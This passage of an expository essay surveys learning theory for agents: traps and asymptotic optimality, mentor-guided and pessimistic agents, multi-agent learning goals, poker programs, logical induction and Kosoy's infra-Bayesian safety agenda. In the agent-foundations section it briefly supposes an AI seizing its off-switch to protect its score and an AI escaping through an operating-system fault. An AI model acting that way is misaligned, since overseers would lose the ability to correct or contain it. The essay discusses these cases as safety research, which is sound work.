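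At the start, trying the second button once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But suppose it tries again in round 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button will ever pay is now 1/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the first button. So the agent never tries again, even if the second button starts paying in round 101.

Lattimore and Hutter then proved that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. In their proof, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. After some round T, a strongly optimal policy must no longer press "down" for long stretches. They then change the environment so that, after round T, a long enough stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further press. The policy never presses "down" for long enough to unlock this reward, so it receives at most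 ½ per round, when an immediate switch to "down" would be worth at least ¾.

The 2011 paper's theorem covers only agents that don't randomise, because the paper defines a policy as a fixed function from histories to actions. Leike and Hutter's 2015 survey of optimality notions lists the strong version as "impossible", but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the theorem with that restriction. An agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t explores less and less often but never stops, so there need not be a round T after which it is sure to miss the reward.

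Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this freedom to build Inq, a randomised agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Inq explores by following "expeditions", plans for the next few rounds that would reveal as much as possible about which environment it is in. The more information an expedition is expected to yield, the more likely Inq is to follow it. Its prior contains only finite uncertainty, so it gradually has less left to learn and explores less. Eventually it can predict the results of any plan well enough to choose the best. The proof assumes a bounded horizon, meaning that the distance the agent plans ahead doesn't keep growing over time.

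Other parts of the 2011 theorem still limit what an agent can do. No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because an environment can run the policy's own program and reward the opposite action. Discounting can rule out more policies. If an agent in round t places half of the importance of its future beyond round 2t, an exploration long enough to matter takes up a fixed share of its life, and no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not.

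### Traps

A *trap* is a state in which reward stays low forever, whatever the agent does next. The smallest example has two environments and one decision. In one environment, moving left first gives a reward of 1 in every round forever, and moving right first gives 0 forever. In the other, the moves are swapped. The two environments are equally likely, and the agent can't tell which one it is in before it moves.

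Suppose that a policy goes left with probability p. After T rounds, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. The average is

½(1 − p)T + ½pT = T/2,

whatever p is. Over 10,000 rounds that is 5,000, compared with Hedge's bound of 59 for two forecasters. Hedge can recover from a bad choice the next day, because its choices don't affect later losses. Here the agent learns which environment it is in only when the information is useless. For this reason, as Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out, nobody can prove a useful regret bound that covers all environments.

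Asymptotic optimality avoids the problem by not counting the mistake. It compares the agent with the best policy *from its present position*, and after the first move all policies are equally good. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in this pair of environments, including one whose first move leaves it with a reward of 0 forever. Lattimore and Hutter recognised in 2011 that an agent could enter a "hell" and still count as optimal, but they thought this was unavoidable when learning in environments with traps.

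In the class of all computable environments, asymptotic optimality also drives agents towards traps. Cohen and colleagues (2020) first prove that a strongly optimal agent must try everything. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to perform some sequence of actions but does so only finitely often. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. An agent that is optimal in every computable environment can't ignore that possibility, so it has to keep trying the sequence.

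If one of those sequences destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. For a risk of one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue. By the theorem, the agent is either "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1. An incapacitated agent is one that, after some point, no longer gets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. That would be no loss for a chess program, but the paper argues that an advanced agent in the real world would have to be severely restricted to be incapacitated in this sense.

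The agent may avoid a trap if the trap goes out of reach. The theorem also assumes that the true environment offers no way of getting close to the maximum reward for ever. Because it is another result about the limit, it gives no time by which the agent will have fallen into a trap. Still, the property that researchers had hoped to prove of an ideal learner makes the learner take risks that a sensible person would refuse. Given this result, Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's failure to keep exploring seems reasonable, although it had looked like a defect.

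### Asking a mentor

One response is to prove a less ambitious property. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its action, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, who need not be an expert, and that the probability of letting the mentor choose goes to zero.

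They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than Inq and two other agents, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed about 7% of its moves to the mentor. The test is a fair illustration of the theorem but weak evidence for the design, since only Mentee had help from a mentor that knew where the traps were.

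In the two-move example, too, the regret depends on the mentor. It disappears if the mentor knows the right move but stays at T/2 if the mentor guesses. Mentee's guarantee also doesn't cover the moves Mentee chooses itself, so a mistaken prediction could still lead it into a trap.

### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter tried to protect those moves as well. Their agent considers just enough of the most likely environments to cover a fraction β of its belief, say 95%, and picks the policy whose worst result in those environments is best. If every policy's worst result is 0, it asks a mentor. In the two-move example it would ask immediately, since either move might lead to 0 forever.

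The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a copy of it that gives a reward of 0 for ever once event E occurs. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (prior weight of μ_E).

Until E happens, the agent can't use the evidence to distinguish μ_E from μ, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent continues to treat μ_E as possible and avoids E. The dogmatic prior relies on the same mechanism, which here serves as protection. The designers don't need to know how to describe E, provided that some program of limited complexity could recognise it.

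If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, the guarantee requires β to be at least 99.999999% for 99% assurance. Training under the mentor can raise the weight, but nobody can calculate the weight for a realistic world. The agent also avoids unprecedented events that would be good. But it does more than copy its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, the agent takes the larger reward more than half the time. Their algorithm is practical only when the set of possible environments is very simple.

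### Narrower classes and newer agents

Researchers can also assume less difficult environments. Much work on learning from rewards assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. This assumption makes strong results possible, but it excludes irreversible mistakes, which are the most important danger. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), Peter Sunehag and Hutter instead limited the number or variety of environments. Their agents act as if the most favourable remaining environment were the true one. For environments without chance, Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of rounds in which the agent falls far short of the best policy from its current position. Yet the two-move class has only two environments, and an optimistic agent still loses T/2 on average, because the single round in which it falls short is the only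 one that affects the outcome.

Recent work has mostly changed the agent while keeping AIXI as the reference point. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad prior can stop AIXI from learning to act optimally, and recommends adding exploration. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward with a more general utility function. An optimal policy still exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to its value.

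Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduce AIQI, an agent that learns to predict its own future rewards without modelling the environment. They prove that its gap from the best policy eventually stays below any chosen ε. The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct predictions for an agent that behaves like AIQI. This requirement is circular because AIQI's behaviour depends on its hypotheses, but theorists know an idealised way to satisfy it. Kim and Lee also repair the proof for an earlier agent, Self-AIXI, because the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions.

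AIQI doesn't solve the problem of traps, because it takes a random action with a small fixed probability forever. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem allows one random action in 10,000. If the agent has two buttons and one of them destroys it, then each round it has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of pressing that button at random, even after it has learned what the button does.

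## What happens when researchers do not agree on the target?

The natural target for an agent learning on its own is to do as well as the best policy for its environment, even if bad priors and traps make this hard to achieve. If the environment contains other learners, the best policy depends on how they learn, and they may be adjusting to the agent at the same time.

Researchers had published hundreds of papers on multi-agent learning before anyone tried to sort out what the theorems were for. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) complained that researchers often left their goals unstated, so nobody could compare their results. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article in 2007 with replies from other researchers, several of whom disagreed with the list of goals it proposed.

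### A game in which the worse move earns more

Two players repeatedly play this game. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player more than Up whatever the column player does, so in game theory Down *dominates* Up. But if the row player always plays Down, an attentive column player will learn to answer with Left, and the row player will earn 2 per round. If the row player always plays Up, the column player will learn to answer with Right, and the row player will earn 3. As Shoham and his co-authors put it, "one cannot separate learning from teaching".

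Regret gives the wrong ranking here. Suppose the column player answers correctly from the start. Over 10,000 rounds, a row player who always plays Up earns 30,000 but has a regret of 10,000, because Down would have earned 40,000 against the same sequence of Rights. A row player who always plays Down earns only 20,000 but has no regret. As with the two traffic links, the problem is that regret is calculated as if the other player's moves would have stayed the same.

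The usual target in game theory is a *Nash equilibrium*, one strategy for each player such that no player can do better by changing only their own. In a single round of this game the only equilibrium is Down and Left, although both players would prefer Up and Right. The repeated game has other equilibria, because a strategy can react to earlier rounds. In one of them, the row player always plays Up, and the column player plays Right but switches to Left if the row player ever plays Down.

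An equilibrium strategy isn't always good advice. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, both players are in equilibrium when they choose each move at random a third of the time. Shoham and colleagues point out that the winners of real tournaments don't play this way. The lawyer who beat 494 other entrants in Toronto in 2005 said he had tried to read his opponents' minds. Someone playing the equilibrium strategy has an even chance in every match, however predictable the opponent is, and would win a knockout of that size about once in 500 attempts.

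Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, thought this was a poor example, because somebody has to win a tournament and there is no reason to expect the winner to have played an equilibrium strategy. They would ask whether the entrants as a group resemble an equilibrium, meaning that no strategy would do better on average against the whole field.

### Three kinds of theorem and five agendas

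Shoham and his co-authors found at least three kinds of result. The most common is a proof that learners reach an equilibrium if they all use the same algorithm. An early example concerns *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. The player counts the opponent's past moves and chooses the best reply to their frequencies. After Rock, Scissors, Paper, Rock, Paper, the frequencies are 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors, so the best reply is Paper, with an expected gain of 0.2 points. This is follow-the-leader from the forecasting problem, applied to a game. Julia Robinson proved that if both players do this in a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies of their moves approach an equilibrium, though in other games they may not.

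Another kind of result is that a player learns the opponent's strategy. In Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's model of "rational learning", each player assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible strategies and updates them after every round. The players' predictions eventually become correct, but only if their starting beliefs do not rule out what actually happens.

An example from the survey shows how strong that assumption is. A learner playing Rock-Paper-Scissors believes that its opponent either plays the equilibrium strategy throughout or plays Rock some number of times first. Suppose the opponent actually plays Rock 90% of the time, and Paper and Scissors 5% of the time each, forever. After the first move that isn't Rock, the learner becomes certain that the opponent will play the equilibrium strategy from then on. No later move can change this belief, because the equilibrium strategy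 could produce any sequence of moves. The learner therefore expects every move to earn zero, although always playing Paper would earn an average of 0.85 points per round.

The last kind is a proof that the learner's payoff reaches some threshold, as in no-regret learning. The survey singles out this work for starting with a criterion for success rather than an algorithm. Most of the other theorems describe what the players end up doing, but not how much they earn.

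To explain why anyone would want these theorems, the authors separated five agendas:

| Agenda | Question | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Can a learning rule calculate an equilibrium or some other property of a game? | The right answer at a reasonable cost |
| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn from one another's behaviour? | Agreement with observed behaviour |
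| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other? | No player gains by switching to another rule |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should the parts of one system learn to work together? | The team's results and the resources it uses |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should an agent learn among independent agents? | A high reward against a stated class of opponents |

Whether fictitious play is a good learning rule depends on what the researcher wants from it. Brown wanted a way to calculate equilibria, and Robinson's convergence theorem was what he needed. A psychologist would ask whether people choose their moves by counting an opponent's past ones. Someone building a trading program would worry that a rival who knows the rule can predict every move. So a convergence theorem alone doesn't give people a reason to study a learning rule.

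### Three definitions of a good learner

Researchers on the non-cooperative agenda have proposed competing definitions of success for what looks like the same task. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows clearly how these definitions differ. In the version Powers and Shoham use in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0.

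With these payoffs, cooperating in a round always earns a player exactly 1 less than defecting would, and gives the other player 3 more. A player's regret is therefore the number of times they have cooperated. Against every opponent, the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates must shrink toward zero as the game gets longer. Hedge, tuned for 10,000 rounds, would cooperate about 118 times on average, whatever the other player did.

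This leads to a low payoff against Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Always cooperating with it earns 30,000 over 10,000 rounds, while Hedge earns about 10,240.

Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, mention a possible repair, which is to expand the comparison class to include strategies that react to the opponent. The learner then has to work out how an opponent such as Tit-for-Tat would have answered moves the learner never made. It can experiment, but some opponents cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever, so trying defection even once permanently ends their cooperation.

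Fudenberg and Levine, who had proposed a form of the no-regret target in 1995, defend it for a different setting, in which players from a large population are matched at random every round. A player is then unlikely to meet the current opponent again soon, or anyone that opponent has met since. Teaching the opponent to cooperate therefore brings almost no benefit, and a player loses little by maximising the current round's payoff.

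*Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) proposed two properties. A learner is "rational" if it settles on a best response whenever the other players settle on stationary policies, which draw every move from the same distribution. It is "convergent" if it always settles on a stationary policy itself. Earlier algorithms had failed to combine the two. Minimax-Q, for instance, learns the cautious equilibrium strategy for a zero-sum game. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, it would keep mixing its moves equally against someone who always played Rock, rather than switching to Paper.

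Bowling and Veloso's algorithm learns quickly while losing and slowly while winning. They proved that it is rational but showed only by experiment that it converges. In 2003 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed an algorithm with both properties in all repeated games with known payoffs, if every learner uses it.

A learner with both properties settles on a stationary policy and plays a best response, so two copies of it must end at an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. In the game of Chicken, two players who dare each other get nothing and two who yield get 2 each. If only one dares, the darer gets 4 and the other gets 1. Players who take turns daring average 2.5, but if they draw their moves independently from the same fixed distribution, neither can average more than about 2.08. Taking turns fails the convergence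 test because it isn't a stationary policy.

The two properties also do not protect against an opponent who keeps changing. Yu-Han Chang and Leslie Kaelbling had already shown in 2002 how a clever opponent could exploit algorithms of this type.

**Targeted optimality, safety and compatibility.** Powers and Shoham wanted conditions on what a learner earns, and on how soon. For any margin ε and risk of failure δ, their three conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ after a limited number of rounds:

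- against an opponent from a chosen target class, the average payoff is within ε of what the best response would earn;
- against anyone else, it is within ε of the security value, the most that a player can guarantee against every opponent;
- against a copy of itself, it is within ε of the learner's worst payoff in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

They proved that their algorithm meets all three if the target class consists of stationary opponents. The algorithm first tries to teach its opponent which reply to choose. In the game with Up and Down, it would play Up slightly more than a third of the time, just enough to make Right the column player's better reply, and earn almost 3.67 per round. If that doesn't work, it tries the best response to the play it has seen, and it falls back on the cautious strategy when its average payoff drops too low.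 The number of rounds required by the proof grows with 1/ε³, so halving the margin ε takes eight times as many rounds.

The strength of the criteria depends on the target class. When that class is stationary opponents, a program that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets all three. It plays the best response to every stationary opponent, it earns at least the security value of 1, and the self-play condition also requires only 1. So with this target class, the new criteria don't fix the flaw that Powers and Shoham found in no-regret learning. In 2007, Powers and colleagues presented algorithms for opponents whose moves depend on a limited number of past rounds. Tit-for-Tat's moves depend only on the previous round, so a learner with that target class has to earn nearly 3 against it.

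Powers and Shoham also ran a tournament of 200,000-round matches across a large collection of games. Their algorithm earned more than its rivals against every opponent except itself, and came a close second in self-play. This supports the design, though they had coded the rival algorithms themselves. They regarded any formal criterion, including their own, as a baseline, and still saw a need for experiments.

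### Was the list of goals right?

In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) objected that the five agendas describe the field in the language of game theory, which often doesn't help. He had worked on simulated robot soccer, where each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents, sees only part of the field and makes a decision ten times a second. This can be written as a game, but nobody knew how to find an equilibrium of it. Stone thought it was more useful to ask which parts of the task to learn, such as when and where to pass, and that each problem needed its own answer. He also noted that teaching works only if the other player is learning, so two teachers who both insist on daring in Chicken get nothing.

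Fudenberg and Levine accepted the agendas but ranked them differently. Economists mostly want to predict behaviour, and above all to know when play will look like an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine had little interest in the normative agenda because it assumes that the players' learning rules start in equilibrium with each other, which is what economists want to explain. But they found prescriptive targets useful for prediction, since people have had a long time to develop good learning rules. Their work on the no-regret property had suggested that a randomised version of fictitious play would describe people better than the exact version.

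Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, doubted that the agendas could be kept apart. One of their examples is a simulated market whose traders switch to whichever bidding strategy has been earning more. Half start with an automated strategy and half with one that imitates human bidding. They all end up with the automated strategy if the market matches buyers and sellers only at set times, and with the human-like one if it matches them continuously. The analysis finds equilibria, describes how a population might adapt and could help someone choose between the two kinds of market, so it belongs to several agendas. However, it assumes that traders pick from a short list of known strategies.

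They also wanted to merge the two prescriptive agendas. Parents who care only about getting their own children to school may still share the driving, and the result looks like a cooperative system even though nobody designed it as one.

Even so, Tuyls and Parsons thought this mixing made it more important for researchers to be clear about their aims. I think the Prisoner's Dilemma supports their view. The no-regret target is sensible for strangers in a large population but harmful to two players who keep meeting, even though the theorem is the same in both cases.

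### Poker

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, meeting the regret target leads to an approximate equilibrium. Suppose that two learners have played many rounds, that the first has averaged a payoff of v, and that each has an average regret of at most ε. No fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than v + ε on average against the second player's average strategy. The second player loses whatever the first wins, so no fixed strategy for the second player would have held the first player's average strategy below v − ε. If both now play their average strategies, the first player gets at least v − ε and could get at most v + ε by switching. The same bounds apply to the second player's losses, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching. For a game with three moves and payoffs between −1 and 1, 10,000 rounds of Hedge bring 2ε down to about 0.03.

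Poker has far too many strategies for anyone to run Hedge on a list of them. Zinkevich et al. (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, instead kept a separate regret for each situation a player can recognise from the cards and bets seen so far, and proved that making these regrets small makes the overall regret small. A program can then play against itself and use its average strategy as an approximate equilibrium. They solved simplified versions of Texas Hold'em with up to 10^12 states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle.

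An equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average in Rock-Paper-Scissors, but it can win at poker, because many bad bets lose money even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit them. Fortune (2019) reports that in January 2017 the program Libratus beat four professionals in one-on-one play over 120,000 hands. Its basic strategy came from a version of the same method, applied to a smaller game that treats similar hands and bets as identical. The equilibrium theorem didn't strictly apply to the full game, so the match was better evidence than the theorem that the program could play it.

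With six players the argument above fails, because one player's loss no longer equals any single opponent's gain. Equilibrium is also a less useful target. Facebook AI gives the example of players who each want to be as far as possible from the others on a ring. Any equal spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of these, so players who each calculate one separately will probably not end up equally spaced.

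Pluribus, the program that beat elite professionals at six-player poker in 2019, used algorithms that are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in such a game. Its developers said their goal was to beat human opponents in the long run, which they could check only by playing, rather than to reach a particular solution concept from game theory.

Both poker programs built on self-play, which belongs to the computational agenda. A theorem that covers only copies of one algorithm is adequate for that agenda, because the programmer controls both sides. Results in poker are weaker evidence about learners that meet unfamiliar agents and could gain by cooperating with them.

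### Later targets

Researchers have continued to use the older criteria. In 2010, *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* took up Powers and Shoham's conditions and described compatibility as stricter than convergence. The 2021 review *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* returned to convergence, for players who respond to one another without coordinating. It describes progress on such learning rules as limited, and its guarantee covers zero-sum games whose state changes as the players act. Regret also remains a target, as in the 2026 paper on bilateral trade that uses Hedge.

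*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) starts from agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. These agents can therefore take into account that another agent running a similar program may act as they do. This could make cooperation rational in cases where an agent that treats its own choice as independent of the other's would defect. In its most general form, the proposal is an ideal like AIXI, and it leaves open how a practical learner should recognise which other agents are similar enough.

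## Should the property come before the algorithm?

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* belongs to *agent foundations*, the study of what agents are and what people can prove about them. An agent here is a system that models the world and uses the model to plan towards goals. Many researchers in the field hope to make future AI safe, including systems far more capable than people. They can't examine such a system yet, so they have to start with something else.

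Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn like a brain, describes two approaches to AI safety research. In *algorithms-first* work, researchers pick a kind of algorithm that might one day reach human-level ability, work out how it could go wrong, and try to fix the problems. In *desiderata-first* work, they look for desiderata, or desired properties, that would make a system safe, and then for an algorithm that provably has them. His main example of desiderata-first work is the *learning-theoretic agenda* of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

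Kosoy compares her method with cryptography. A cryptographer proves that if some mathematical problem is hard, a protocol is secure against every attack within the model, including attacks nobody has thought of. Repairing an algorithm one failure at a time gives no such assurance. Kosoy also worries about aspects of agency that nobody understands. An AI that lacks one of them is probably too weak to protect people from dangerous AI, while an AI that has it for reasons nobody knows probably has the wrong goals.

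Byrnes suspects that such proofs hide the difficulty. Whenever he considers an algorithm that might reach human level, he finds it very hard to guarantee corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. A desiderata-first argument can make this look simple: seizing the off-switch would lower the AI's score, and a theorem guarantees a high score, so the AI won't seize it. Byrnes can't point to a mistake, but he thinks the argument is too easy. If an algorithm needs a special feature to avoid some failure, no theorem can guarantee a high score without that feature, and the proof would have to cover the failure explicitly.

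He grants that the two approaches can overlap. Someone who proves a useful theorem about an algorithm can call the proven property a desideratum afterwards, and researchers who start from desiderata usually have a few algorithms in mind.

### Prices for mathematical statements

Someone who knows how to compute π may still not know whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, though they could find out just by thinking for longer. Ordinary probability theory rules out this kind of doubt, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

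Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a partial solution in *Logical Induction* (2016). They began by collecting 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner with limited time to think. No reasoner can have all 17. For instance, if its probabilities are computable and become logically consistent in the limit, it can't also become certain of every true general statement as it sees more examples. They therefore aimed at only two properties: the probabilities should be computable, and nobody should be able to make unlimited money in practice by betting against them. They then proved that versions of ten more properties on the list follow from these two.

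The *logical induction criterion* makes "unlimited money" precise by treating probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50% means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Every day the reasoner publishes its prices and traders respond, while a separate process slowly proves theorems one after another. A trader can be any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, so on day n the calculation may take n² or n³ steps, for example, but not 2^n. The reasoner meets the criterion if no such trader can win without limit while risking only a limited sum. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, notes that the exact time limit is not crucial to the definition.

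Suppose that the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 15 cents for more and more distant digits. As far as anyone knows, a tenth of the digits are 7s, and no fast method predicts which ones. A trader with $1 could sell shares in one digit at a time, waiting for a proof of that digit before selling any more. On each share it gains 15 cents if the digit is not a 7 and loses 85 cents if it is. If it never puts more than a tenth of its money at risk, it can't lose more than its original dollar. After 1,000 digits, of which 100 are 7s, the trader has

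(1 + 0.1 × 15/85)^900 × 0.9^100 ≈ 183 dollars,

and the sum keeps growing. A reasoner that meets the criterion can't leave the price at 15 cents. It can't leave it at 5 cents either, because another trader would then profit by buying. For distant digits the price must approach 10 cents, long before the reasoner could compute the digits themselves.

Similar arguments explain other properties. Suppose a program outputs a single number for each input, and the reasoner gives a probability of 100% both to "the output for 7 is 0" and to "the output for 7 is 1". A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $2 and pay out at most $1. If the reasoner makes the same mistake for input after input, the trader's profit has no limit. So the reasoner must learn that the two prices should add up to no more than $1, even for inputs on which it hasn't had time to run the program. It also learns to trust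 its future beliefs more than its present ones.

Garrabrant and colleagues build such a reasoner using the fact that for any trader there are prices at which it makes no trades, because they match its own estimates. Their algorithm works through a list of all eligible traders, adding more each day. It merges their trades into those of one big trader and sets prices that the big trader can't exploit.

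The algorithm is far too slow to use because it has to keep simulating a growing number of arbitrary strategies, most of which are irrelevant to any question a person wants answered. It also can't prioritize the more important questions. Its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The guarantee is also asymptotic, a weakness that a faster computer wouldn't remove. The paper proves that changing the prices on a finite number of days doesn't affect whether a reasoner meets the criterion, so no finite record of prices could show whether a running program has the property. Although it doesn't give engineers a design to build, logical induction is a strong example of desiderata-first work, because the paper replaced much of a long wish list with one definition and showed that something satisfies it.

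### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Kosoy's agenda begins with AIXI and its flaws. She looks for learners with regret bounds. Each learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the environment, and its regret is how much worse it does than someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start. Such a bound usually requires *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is on the list.

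Without realizability, more data may not help. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin: it lands heads 90% of the time, or it lands heads 10% of the time. The learner starts out thinking them equally likely, but the coin is actually fair. After 100 tosses, a gap of 10 between heads and tails is typical. If there are 55 heads and 45 tails, Bayes's rule gives the first hypothesis odds of 9^10 to one, or about 3.5 billion to one. The learner would then pay 85 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and is worth 50 cents. If tails later lead by 10, it becomes just as sure of the other wrong hypothesis.

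Hedge doesn't need realizability, because it observes every option's loss and is only compared with those options. Theorists know much less about learners whose actions change what happens next, which are the ones Kosoy cares about. In a realistic world, such a learner can't include the whole truth among its hypotheses, because a complete description of the world would include the computer that the learner runs on. A second learner causes the same problem, because if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, neither simulation finishes.

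Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to deal with this. A hypothesis in ordinary Bayesian learning is one probability distribution over what might happen, but in infra-Bayesianism it is a *convex set* of distributions, which contains every mixture of its members. The set can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every odd-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all distributions in which the odd-numbered bits are 0, whatever the even-numbered bits are.

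Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the learner then chooses the policy whose worst result in the set is best:

max over policies π of the minimum over μ in C of V(π, μ),

where C is the set and V(π, μ) is the expected reward of π if μ is the true distribution.

A hypothetical delivery firm can send its van by a short road over a bridge or by a longer road. If the bridge is open, the short road earns 1 and the long road earns 0.6. If it is closed, the short road earns 0 and the long road earns 0.4, because diverted traffic crowds it. Each day, the bridge is open with probability 90% in environment A and 40% in environment B.

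| | Average in A | Average in B | Average if A and B are equally likely | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Long road | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

A Bayesian who thinks A and B equally likely takes the short road, while an infra-Bayesian whose hypothesis is the set of A, B and everything between them takes the long road. The infra-Bayesian can expect at least 0.48 a day if the probability that the bridge is open always lies between 40% and 90%. This guarantee holds even if the probability changes daily by a rule too complicated for the agent to represent, because the true environment only has to fit the set, not appear on a list of exact descriptions.

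This guarantee is weaker than one on ordinary regret. If A is the true environment, the long road yields 0.58 a day when the short road would have yielded 0.90, so ordinary regret grows by 0.32 every day. Infra-Bayesian regret doesn't count this as a loss, because it compares the agent with the best worst case, 0.48. A learner can do better if it also considers narrower sets and finds that one of them fits. For example, if it learned that the probability stays between 70% and 90%, it would switch to the short road, whose worst case is then 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the long road. The widest set, which contains all distributions, fits every environment, but an agent that relied on it could guarantee only the reward it can get whatever happens.

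Sets of distributions also help with pure prediction. Solomonoff induction, which weights programs by length as AIXI does, is the standard ideal for predicting a sequence without special knowledge of its source. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, but the odd bits prevent one version of Solomonoff induction from ever fully learning this rule. At infinitely many even positions, the probability it gives to the correct bit stays clearly below 1. The set of all distributions that obey the rule is a partial hypothesis that leaves the odd bits open. Kosoy proved that, under certain technical conditions, a single forecaster can learn every true partial hypothesis in a countable family with probability 1. Not all Bayesian predictors fail on such sequences, though. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that a different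 version of Solomonoff induction does learn computable rules of this sort, even when the whole sequence is uncomputable.

Byrnes pointed out that prediction markets can also use partial knowledge, since a trader can bet on the even bits and ignore the odd ones. He prefers them because he thinks they are closer to how the brain learns, and he worries that infra-Bayesianism may need too much computation. Kosoy replied that such a market only makes forecasts, and it isn't clear how to apply it to an agent that acts. She also said that infra-Bayesianism has fast algorithms in some simple special cases. That leaves open whether it would need too much computation for the rich hypotheses that a capable agent would need.

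### From high reward to safety

A regret bound helps with safety only if a high score means safe behaviour. One of Kosoy's attempts to find such a score is the *Hippocratic principle*, which requires an AI not to make things worse than if the user had carried on alone, judged by the user's own expectations.

In the algorithm she proposed for this, the user and the AI share one keyboard. At each step the AI either types or lets the user type, and the user keeps reporting how likely she is to succeed or fail within the next hour, day and so on without more help. If the user correctly reports a 1% risk of disaster in the next hour, the AI could draw five plans at random from its model of what she might do in that hour, and carry out the one it expects her to be happiest with later. The chance that any of the five is disastrous is at most 5%, so the risk stays within that limit even if the AI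 mistakes every disaster for a triumph. If such an AI could choose from all possible plans, it might choose disaster for certain. The AI takes over the keyboard only if it can show that the likely benefit outweighs the added risk.

This makes the assumptions easy to see. The user has to judge her own risks well, and the AI's model of her has to be accurate within a known margin. The guarantee covers only what the AI types, not an escape through a fault in the operating system. To prevent such an escape, Kosoy has suggested running the program in encrypted form, which is very slow.

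Kosoy treats assumptions like these as temporary. She starts with as many as she needs, provided that some of the core difficulty remains, and tries to weaken them once she has a solution. For instance, an earlier version of the scheme assumed that the user never falls into a trap, and the Hippocratic version drops that assumption.

### An algorithm that a computer can run

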